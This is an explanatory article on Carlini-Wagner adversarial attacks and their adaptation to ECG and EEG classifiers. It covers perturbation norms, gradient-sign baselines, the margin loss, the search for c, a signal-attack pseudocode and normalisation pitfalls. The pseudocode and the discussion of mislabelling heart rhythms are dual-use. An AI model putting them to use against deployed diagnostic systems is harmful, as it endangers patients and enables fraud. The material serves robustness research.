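# Carlini-Wagner attacks on time-series classifiers and their use against physiological signals

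## Signals, classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) designed the attack for images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Other researchers have since adapted it to sampled signals, including the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's.

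Much of the interest in these signals comes from medicine. When *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang et al., 2019) examined attacks on ECG classifiers, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared several diagnostic systems based on deep learning. If such a system labels a disturbed rhythm as normal, the patient may miss the best time for treatment. The opposite error can lead to needless treatment or support a false insurance claim.

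### Signals as arrays of numbers

A digital recorder measures a voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the sampling rate is the number of samples per second, in hertz (Hz). A recorder with several sensors produces several sequences of samples at once, called channels, so a recording is an array of channels by samples. A 30-second ECG from a single lead (one pair of measuring points on the body) at 300 Hz is a 1 × 9,000 array. Four seconds of EEG from 22 scalp electrodes at 250 Hz is a 22 × 1,000 array.

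Electrodes on the skin pick up the ECG, and a classifier can use it to detect arrhythmia, meaning any abnormal heart rhythm. The EEG comes from electrodes on the scalp, where the voltages are far weaker. Classifiers use it to detect epileptic seizures, or to identify which movement a person is imagining so that a computer can turn it into a command.

In both cases the developer trains a model on labelled recordings to predict the label of a new one. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, calls the general task time-series classification, where a time series is any sequence of values ordered in time. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an ECG example, a 2017 competition to tell atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) from normal rhythm, other rhythms and noise. The organisers used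 12,186 recordings of 9 to 61 seconds, which patients made themselves.

Recordings differ in offset and amplitude for reasons that have nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as how well an electrode touches the skin. Z-score normalisation removes these differences. It subtracts the recording's mean μ from every sample and divides by its standard deviation σ:

x̃ₜ = (xₜ − μ) / σ

After each recording is normalised to zero mean and unit variance, a value of 0.1 means a tenth of that recording's standard deviation, and adding the same constant to every raw sample has no effect. An attacker who ignores the normalisation can therefore get a misleading result. *ECGadv* handles the problem by keeping the altered ECG at zero mean and unit variance. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of a classifier for particle-accelerator equipment,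 compares two versions of the attack, one that recomputed μ and σ after each change to the signal and one that kept them at their original values. When μ and σ were fixed, the attack could exploit artefacts that did not carry over to the deployed system.

Another difference between images and signals is that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1, and an attack on an image must stay within that range. Chen and colleagues impose no such limits on an ECG.

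### Logits, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier network turns the array x into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Suppose an ECG network gives logits of 3 for normal rhythm, 2 for atrial fibrillation, and 0 each for other rhythms and noise. The softmax yields probabilities of about 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03, so the label is "normal". The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is always the class with the largest logit. To change the label to "atrial fibrillation", an attacker has to close the gap of 1 between the top two logits.

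The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their logits tie for the highest. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input x that moves it across a decision boundary, so the network labels x correctly but mislabels x + δ.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular label t that the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks more powerful, and report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label.

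Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient, which is how much the network's error would rise or fall if each sample of the input moved slightly. A black-box attacker knows at most the network's outputs, but can still exploit transfer, where a perturbation made on one network sometimes works on another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured transfer between six models that classify handwritten digits. The perturbations always fooled the model they were made for, and fooled the other models in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair.

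### Three ways to measure δ

"Small" needs a definition, and this literature mostly takes it from three norms:

- L0 counts the samples that change.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest absolute change to any one sample.

They can differ greatly for the same perturbation. The table compares three changes to a normalised ECG of 9,000 samples, with amplitudes in standard deviations of the recording.

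| Change to the recording | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample moves by 0.1 | 9,000 | 9.49 | 0.1 |
| Half a second (150 samples) moves by 0.77 | 150 | 9.49 | 0.77 |
| One sample moves by 9.49 | 1 | 9.49 | 9.49 |

All three perturbations have the same L2 norm, although one is a faint ripple over the whole trace and another is a single large spike. At constant amplitude, the L2 norm also grows with the square root of the number of samples, so L2 figures from recordings of different lengths are not directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner took all three norms from earlier work on images and left the search for a better measure to others.

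### Smallest change or most damage

An attacker can set up the search in two ways. A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

where y is the correct label and p says which norm is in use. For a targeted attack the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε beforehand and does as much damage as it can within it:

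maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here J is the loss, a measure of the network's error. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimal-perturbation attack.

Minimal-perturbation and fixed-budget attacks both estimate the same curve, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than the budget ε. If those smallest sizes are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.30 for four recordings, an ideal attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change three of the four labels, leaving an accuracy of 25%. With a budget of 0.01, the attacker could change none. A minimal-perturbation attack estimates the whole curve in one run, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives one point for each ε.

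Comparing defences at a single value of ε, the maximum perturbation size, can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for published defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. For signals, someone must also decide how large a change to an ECG counts as small before a fixed-budget attack can run.

Researchers also score the two kinds of attack differently, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*. They report a success rate at a stated ε for fixed-budget attacks, and the mean or median size of δ for minimal-perturbation attacks. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, so an attack with a 90% success rate at ε = 0.1 cannot be ranked against one with a median of 0.04 without success rates at other budgets.

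Networks are generally too irregular for either search to guarantee an exact solution. A minimal-perturbation attack returns a δ that works but may be larger than necessary, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum. Similarly, a fixed-budget attack can fail even when a harmful δ exists within the budget.

### The gradient-sign attacks

The standard fixed-budget attacks all follow the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Close to x the loss behaves roughly like a straight-line function, so a perturbation δ raises it by about Σ δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at sample i. If no sample may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every sample moves by exactly ε in the direction of its own gradient:

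x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The perturbation requires only one gradient computation. If no gradient is exactly zero, the perturbation moves every sample up or down by the same amount, as in the table's top row.

The same argument explains why such faint changes work. For a linear unit with n weights of average magnitude m, FGSM shifts the output by εmn, which is 900m for 9,000 samples and ε = 0.1. Random noise of the same amplitude mostly cancels out. If the weights are about equal in size, random signs typically shift the output by only about 9.5m. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this contrast on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hard to read, left a network's accuracy at 51%, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

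A straight-line approximation gets worse with distance, and FGSM takes its whole step at once. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. It starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

where the clip operation pulls any sample that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For a targeted version, the attacker puts t in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes the target label more likely.

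Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises the clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

where Π projects the result back onto the set of inputs that the budget allows. Under an L∞ budget, projection and clipping are the same operation. What then separates PGD from BIM in practice is the starting point, which PGD usually draws at random from within the budget.

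Mądry and colleagues also tested how much PGD's result depends on its random starting point. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence comes from images and may not apply to networks that classify heartbeats. For time series, *GENADA* (2026) still lists FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD as the standard gradient-based baselines.

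### From images to time series

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen label. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss, and searched for a suitable weight. FGSM followed in 2014 as a faster substitute for this optimisation. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to searching for the smallest perturbation, using a different loss.

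Attacks on time-series classifiers came later. In 2018, Oregi and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a series by its resemblance to known examples, on one simulated data set. *ECGadv* appeared as a preprint in January 2019. The first broad survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019), appeared two months later. It used all 85 data sets then in the UCR archive, a standard benchmark collection with data ranging from engine noise to coffee-bean spectra.

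For each data set they trained a residual network, in which short filters slide along the time axis and later layers combine what the filters detect. They then perturbed the test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1. On average, FGSM cut accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%, though the paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. FGSM lowered accuracy on the coffee spectra from 100% to 50%, and BIM lowered accuracy on spectra of cured ham from 80% to 21%. The perturbed series also transferred to a second network with a different architecture, reducing its accuracy by 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with BIM.

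Short series were harder to attack. A data set on Italian electricity demand, with only 24 samples per series, was the second hardest of the 85. In the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plot from it, the label changed only once ε reached 0.3. This fits the linear argument, in which the effects of many tiny changes add up, so the total grows with the number of samples. Three of the six hardest data sets were simulated, possibly because their classes differ too clearly for a small perturbation to hide the difference.

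Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define an adversarial attack as a search for the smallest perturbation, but both attacks they ran use a fixed budget. Their averages show how much damage is possible with a budget of 0.1. They don't show the smallest perturbation that would have changed the classification of a given series, which a Carlini-Wagner attack estimates.

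## The Carlini-Wagner objective and how it is solved

### From a constraint to a penalty

For a targeted attack on an image, the minimal-perturbation problem reads

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The condition on the label makes this problem hard to solve. C is constant over whole regions of inputs and jumps at decision boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers a function fastest, and a zero gradient gives no such direction.

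Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. Within the pixel range, they minimised

c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t)

where J(x + δ, t) is the cross-entropy with the target in place of the correct label, −log Fₜ(x + δ). Their paper asks for the smallest c that produces the target label, but since c multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial image actually comes from the largest c that still works. The method would be exact if J were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. For a neural network it is only an approximation.

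Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and moved the constant to the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here f can be any function that is zero or negative exactly when the label is t, and a larger c now gives more weight to changing the label. In a talk on the paper, Carlini and Wagner gave two ideas behind the design: gradient descent should work for breaking networks because it works very well for training them, and the choice of loss function matters.

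### Why the attack uses logits

To choose f, Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on 1,000 attacks against a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives their results for randomly chosen target classes. The mean distances include only successful attacks.

| Misclassification function f | Success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class, plus a constant | 100% | 4.35 |
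| Largest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same difference, with a smooth cut-off | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| A second logarithmic function of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Largest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| The same logit difference, with a smooth cut-off | 100% | 3.53 |

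The logit difference with a plain cut-off gave the smallest perturbations among the functions that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, although in this table it never failed. Its perturbations were about 25% larger than those from the logit difference, whereas three of the functions built on probabilities failed on around half the targets. (The formula the paper prints for the second logarithmic function takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it must contain a misprint.)

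Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target class's logit rises almost linearly along this line, but the softmax turns that rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability is nearly flat close to the original image and steep further on. They put the average gradient at about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, around the original image and at about one half at the nearest adversarial one.

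No single c works well both before and after the image starts to move. To move the image, c has to be large enough to make up for a gradient of one millionth. Once the image has moved, the same c makes the distance term negligible, and the search takes the quickest route to the target class. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ with the function that measures how far the target class's probability falls below 0.5, the average constant was 10⁶. Logits have no such flat region, so one moderate c can work throughout the search.

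They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well because the logarithm cancels most of the flattening. The derivative of −log Fₜ with respect to the target's logit is Fₜ − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. Probably more important, cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so the optimiser keeps adding distance to make the mistake more confident. The cut-off logit difference is already zero by then, and as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the algorithm can then minimise distance alone.

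### The margin loss and the confidence κ

The version that Carlini and Wagner finally adopted has one more parameter:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

This is the margin loss. The inner maximum is the largest logit among the non-target classes, and the difference is how far the target's logit falls below it. In the ECG example with logits of 3 for normal rhythm, 2 for atrial fibrillation and 0 for each of the other two classes, the difference is 1 if the target is atrial fibrillation and 3 if the target is noise.

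With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as the next most likely class (e⁵ ≈ 148). Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when they wanted the smallest perturbation and raised it when they wanted perturbations to transfer to other networks. In one experiment, they trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. The share of perturbations that transferred from one network to the other rose linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

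The same value of κ can be stricter for one model than for another, because κ is measured in logits and networks differ in how large their logits are. If one network's logits are ten times another's and the two otherwise behave identically, κ = 5 for the first is as strict as κ = 0.5 for the second.

For an untargeted attack, the loss can instead compare the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. Carlini and Wagner left this version out of their experiments. They regard it as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running the targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

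### A four-sample example

A linear model with two classes is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the signal has four samples, and the correct class leads the target by a margin of 1. When the signal changes by δ, the lead becomes 1 + w·δ, with weights w = (4, −2, 2, −1). With κ = 0, the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(1 + w·δ, 0)

While the lead is positive, the gradient of this expression is 2δ + cw. Setting it to zero gives δ = −(c/2)w. The squared length of w is 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25, so the remaining lead is 1 − 12.5c, which reaches zero at c = 0.08.

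| c | δ | Lead remaining | L2 norm of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (−0.04, 0.02, −0.02, 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | (−0.08, 0.04, −0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.08 | (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) | 0 | 0.2 |

When c is below 0.08, the attack stops before it reaches the decision boundary, because moving further would increase the distance term by more than it would reduce the margin loss term. For c of 0.08 or more, the solution stays at the same point exactly on the boundary, where moving further would add distance without reducing the margin loss.

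The same answer follows from geometry. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an earlier attack, shows that for a linear two-class model, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary moves x at right angles to it. The length of this change is the lead divided by the length of w, here 1/5 = 0.2. Each sample moves in proportion to its weight, so the first moves four times as far as the last, whereas a gradient-sign attack would move all four by the same amount.

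If the attacker requires a confidence κ, the lead must fall from 1 to −κ. The perturbation grows to (1 + κ)/5 and the smallest sufficient c to 0.08(1 + κ), so a κ of 1 doubles both.

In the same example, the cut-off keeps the margin loss from overshooting when c is too large. The cross-entropy for this model is log(1 + exp(1 + w·δ)), and with c = 0.16 it leads to the same point on the boundary as the margin loss. With c = 1.6 it overshoots, giving a δ of length about 0.56, nearly three times what is necessary. The margin loss still gives a length of 0.2 at ten times its own threshold.

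### Searching for c and running the descent

In a real network, nobody knows the threshold for c in advance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. In the linear model, a large c does not enlarge the perturbation, because the direction of steepest descent is the same everywhere. In a network that direction changes from point to point, and a large c makes the first steps follow the quickest way of changing the label, which may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary.

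They therefore look for the smallest c that works, using a binary search that halves the range of candidates at each step. In the linear example, a search that starts at 0.03 and doubles c after every failure would try 0.03 and 0.06, which fail, and then 0.12, which succeeds. It would then try 0.09 (success), 0.075 (failure) and 0.0825 (success), closing in on 0.08. In a network, the smallest workable c is not always the best one, but in 70% of cases its perturbation was within 5% of the best that any c produced, and in 98% it was within 30%.

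For each c, the attack runs a full gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts each variable's step size to its recent gradients. All three reached solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster.

Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions used 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per attack. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam reached 95% of its final result within the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. The published code for the L0 version, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), defaults to 1,000 steps, a learning rate (the basic step size) of 0.01 and an initial c of 0.001.

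Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, where the objective is lower than at nearby points but higher than at some point further away. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner run it from several random starting points, each no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Keeping pixels in range

Adam does not enforce limits on pixel values. One remedy is to clip every pixel back into range after each step. This interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because clipping changes the input without updating that information. Another is to leave the variables unbounded and clip them only inside the loss function. A pixel that has drifted far beyond its maximum then has a gradient of zero, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back.

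The third remedy replaces each pixel with a new variable v that has no limits:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. Whatever value the optimiser gives vᵢ, the pixel stays between 0 and 1. Pixels that start at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite vᵢ, so the code adjusts the scale slightly. The complete L2 attack is then

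minimise over v: ‖½(tanh(v) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(v) + 1))

The tanh step is the most recognisable part of the algorithm, but it is one of the less important parts. With the margin loss and random targets on MNIST, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

An image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo a very small perturbation. When rounding made an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner restored it by changing one pixel at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on the rounded image. Digitised recordings have the same limitation because a recorder's converter also outputs whole numbers.

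### The L0 and L∞ versions

The number of changed pixels, L0, has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner reduce it by running the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to the misclassification, restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value, and bar the attack from changing it again. They stop when the L2 attack fails using only the remaining pixels.

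The gradient of the L∞ norm acts only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, gradient descent reduces one change, the other becomes the largest, and the search oscillates between them. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes fall below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues, stopping when it can no longer bring every change below the threshold.

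### Results on images and defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner tested all three versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), and every attack succeeded. For the easiest target class, the mean L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST, against 2.11 for *DeepFool*, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it was 0.32 against 0.91. The L∞ version could give an ImageNet image any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

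The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though it never took more than a few minutes per image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still calls it the state of the art for low L2 distance, but too slow for defenders who want to train networks on adversarial examples.

The paper became well known largely because it broke defensive distillation. In this defence, the developer trains one network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The developer then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's output probabilities, again at temperature T, and deploys it at T = 1. In its original tests, the defence had cut an existing attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

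Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the protection from defensive distillation to the scale of the logits. A network that learns to give confident answers with its logits divided by a temperature T of 100 has to produce logits about 100 times larger. The summed absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the division is removed after training, the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class. An existing L0 attack succeeded on 96.4% of images after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again and made two other small changes.

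In the longer paper, Carlini and Wagner made the same point without adjusting the attack for the defence. In a distilled network, gradients through the softmax are often so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which stops methods that rely on probabilities. The margin loss avoids this problem because it uses the logits before the softmax. They reported 100% success against distilled networks for all three norms, and found essentially no correlation between temperature and perturbation size (−0.05).

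Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, although their averages for random targets show some benefit. The mean L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so a distilled CIFAR-10 network needed nearly twice the perturbation. That is still far from the near-immunity that earlier tests had suggested.

### What changes for a signal

Chen and colleagues set no limits on ECG values, so they did not need tanh and could run Adam directly on the samples. They kept the margin loss with κ = 0 and used a learning rate of 0.005. In their preferred version, they also replaced the L2 norm with a measure of smoothness. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner* (Villalba, 2020), an implementation from Johns Hopkins University, makes limits optional, with none set by default. Real recorders have a maximum voltage, however. An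 attacker who needs a signal that a particular device could have produced can impose limits with clipping or tanh.

Normalisation removes any part of δ that only shifts or rescales the recording, so that part never reaches the network but still counts towards the measured distance.

Normalisation can also make an apparently successful attack fail. In the four-sample example, suppose x has a mean of zero and the system subtracts the mean of whatever signal it receives. The solution δ = (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) has a mean of −0.03, so subtracting the mean raises every sample by 0.03. Since the weights add up to 3, the lead goes back up by 0.09 and the label does not change.

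To get the right answer, the attacker includes the subtraction in the model and computes gradients through it. The effective weights become w minus its mean of 0.75, which is (3.25, −2.75, 1.25, −1.75), with a squared length of 22.75. The smallest perturbation is now about (−0.143, 0.121, −0.055, 0.077), which sums to zero and has a length of 0.21 instead of 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation requires a similar correction.

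The optimiser changes all samples in all channels together. For the 30-second ECG described earlier, δ has 9,000 entries, and for the four-second EEG it has 22,000. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every entry, so each step needs only one pass regardless of the size of δ, although the pass takes longer for a longer signal. As in the linear example, most of the perturbation goes where the network is most sensitive. This may be a single electrode, because the L2 objective does not require the perturbation to be spread evenly over the channels.

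The right c also depends on the length and units of the signal. In the linear model, the threshold is twice the lead divided by the squared length of w, so doubling the number of samples with similar weights halves the threshold. Expressing the same signal in microvolts instead of millivolts makes every squared distance a million times larger, and c must grow by the same factor. An attacker therefore can't rely on a value that worked for images or another recording format and has to search for c again.

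In pseudocode, the L2 attack on a signal looks like this, with N for the system's normalisation:

```
input:  signal x (channels × samples), target t, confidence κ,
        logits Z, normalisation N, first constant c
low ← 0;  high ← none;  best ← none

repeat for each search step:
    δ ← 0;  restart Adam;  success ← false
    repeat for each gradient step:
        z ← Z(N(x + δ))
        lead ← (largest z[i] with i ≠ t) − z[t]
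        if the label is t and lead ≤ −κ:
            success ← true
            if best is none or ‖δ‖² < ‖best‖²:  best ← δ
        loss ← ‖δ‖² + c · max(lead, −κ)
        δ ← Adam step on δ that lowers loss

    if success:  high ← c
    else:        low ← c
    if high is none:  c ← 2c
    else:             c ← (low + high) / 2

return best
```

The program keeps the smallest successful δ from any step, because the last δ may fall just short of the decision boundary. If no step succeeds, the program returns nothing, but an adversarial perturbation may still exist.

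### Why the result is only an upper bound

In the linear example, the attack finds the true minimum of 0.2 because the boundary is flat and the objective has a single lowest point. A deep network's boundary is curved, and separate parts of it may lie at different distances from x. Gradient descent follows the local slope to one of these parts, which may not be the nearest. Too few steps or a badly chosen learning rate make the estimate of the minimum distance worse.

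Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how large the gap can be. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove no adversarial example exists within a given distance. By running it at different distances, they located the true minimum to within 0.001. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. They therefore used a tiny MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and a second copy trained on adversarial examples. For each combination of network and norm, they ran 90 attacks, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for ten images.

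On the ordinary network under L∞, the proofs finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the Carlini-Wagner attack's result averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The true minimum was smaller by an average of 11.6% per case. On the adversarially trained copy, the gap was also 11.6% under L∞ and 6.3% under L1, which adds up the absolute changes. In some cases the gap was much larger, often 30% or 40%.

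The cause was local minima. In the worst cases, the first steps of the descent led away from the nearest adversarial example. Random starting points, which the 2016 paper had recommended, did not help much. Taking a small first step towards the true solution helped much more, but an attacker would need to know the solution to do this.

Extending these figures to an ECG or EEG classifier would be risky. Carlini and colleagues did not test the L2 norm, for which the attack was designed, and their network was far smaller than any in practical use. They could also measure the gap only for inputs on which the proof finished. Larger comparisons rank attacks only against one another, but they also suggest that a single attack can miss the smallest perturbation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in 815 experiments, and none reached a full score for optimality.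 Combining several attacks should therefore give a tighter bound than any one of them.

The bound is more useful for showing that a classifier is weak than that it is robust. One small perturbation that works proves that the classifier is fragile at that input, but a large one may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search missed a smaller one. Defensive distillation, for example, appeared robust because earlier attacks failed to find small perturbations that existed.

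### Outputs that are not labels

The penalty form also works for models that output something other than a class, if the attacker can replace the margin loss. Speech recognition, which turns a one-dimensional signal into a sentence, was an early case. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks that make a system transcribe a recording as a phrase the attacker chooses, and measures the perturbation in decibels relative to the original sound. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) formulates the attack as minimising ‖δ‖₂² plus c times a transcription loss, while keeping δ below a loudness limit. The attack lowers this limit until it finds no more solutions, much as the L∞ attack on images lowers τ.

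A forecasting model outputs a series of future values, so it has no decision boundary to cross. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the margin loss with the mean squared error between the model's forecast and the attacker's target forecast. It also drops c and clips the perturbed series to within ε = 0.25 of the normalised original, which turns the method into a fixed-budget attack. A second loss compares the frequency content of the perturbed input with that of the original, and the frequency content of the forecast with that of the target. A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two losses. The experiments covered six data sets and two forecasting models, with a target 10% above the true values. On ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from an electricity transformer, one model's forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.420 relative to the target before the attack.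 PGD reduced this to 0.357, the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack to 0.349 and the version with the frequency loss to 0.340. Feng and colleagues also say that both versions beat the gradient-sign attacks at making the forecast as wrong as possible, but their figures support this on only one of the two data sets tested. On ETTh1, FGSM and PGD raised the error to 0.517 and 0.531, while the two Carlini-Wagner versions raised it to only 0.490 and 0.498.

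## Ways to measure the size of a change to a signal

A Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation by whatever measure the attacker puts in the objective. Carlini and Wagner used L2, L0 and L∞. Signal researchers have tried several others, partly because a perturbation with a small L2 norm can make an ECG trace look wrong, and partly because delaying a heartbeat slightly produces a large L2 distance.

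### Length and scale

The L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of samples, so a change of 0.1 in every sample has an L2 norm of 0.98 on a 96-sample excerpt, 9.49 on the 9,000-sample ECG and 14.8 on the EEG with 22,000 values. Recording the ECG at 600 Hz instead of 300 Hz doubles the number of samples and so multiplies the norm by 1.41, although the voltages have not changed.

The root mean square (RMS) removes this dependence:

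RMS(δ) = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

It is 0.1 in all of these cases. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) goes one step further and compares the perturbation with the recording, in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀( RMS(x) / RMS(δ) )

A normalised recording has an RMS of 1, so a perturbation with an RMS of 0.1 gives 20 decibels, and one with an RMS of 0.01 gives 40. With a raw recording, the mean of x has to be subtracted first, because a constant offset at the electrode would otherwise inflate RMS(x) and make δ look smaller than it is.

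For a single recording, L2, RMS and SNR rank candidate perturbations in the same order, so the smallest δ is the same under each. However, an attacker who replaces ‖δ‖₂² with the mean square must divide the trade-off constant c by n. RMS and SNR are useful for comparing results between recordings.

Both are averages, so they can be small even when part of the signal changes a lot. In the 22-channel EEG, for example, the overall RMS is 0.1 if the change has an RMS of 0.47 on one electrode and the other 21 are unchanged.

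### Why a line plot shows more than an image

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two arrays of numbers between −1 and 1. The second array is a copy of the first with a few changes of 0.1. The two are hard to tell apart as grey-scale images, but the changes stand out in line plots.

A change of 0.1 is 5% of the full range. It changes a pixel's brightness by about 13 of 256 grey levels in an image, and moves the line by 5 millimetres in a plot 10 centimetres high. A line plot also joins neighbouring samples, so moving a single sample in a flat stretch creates a peak.

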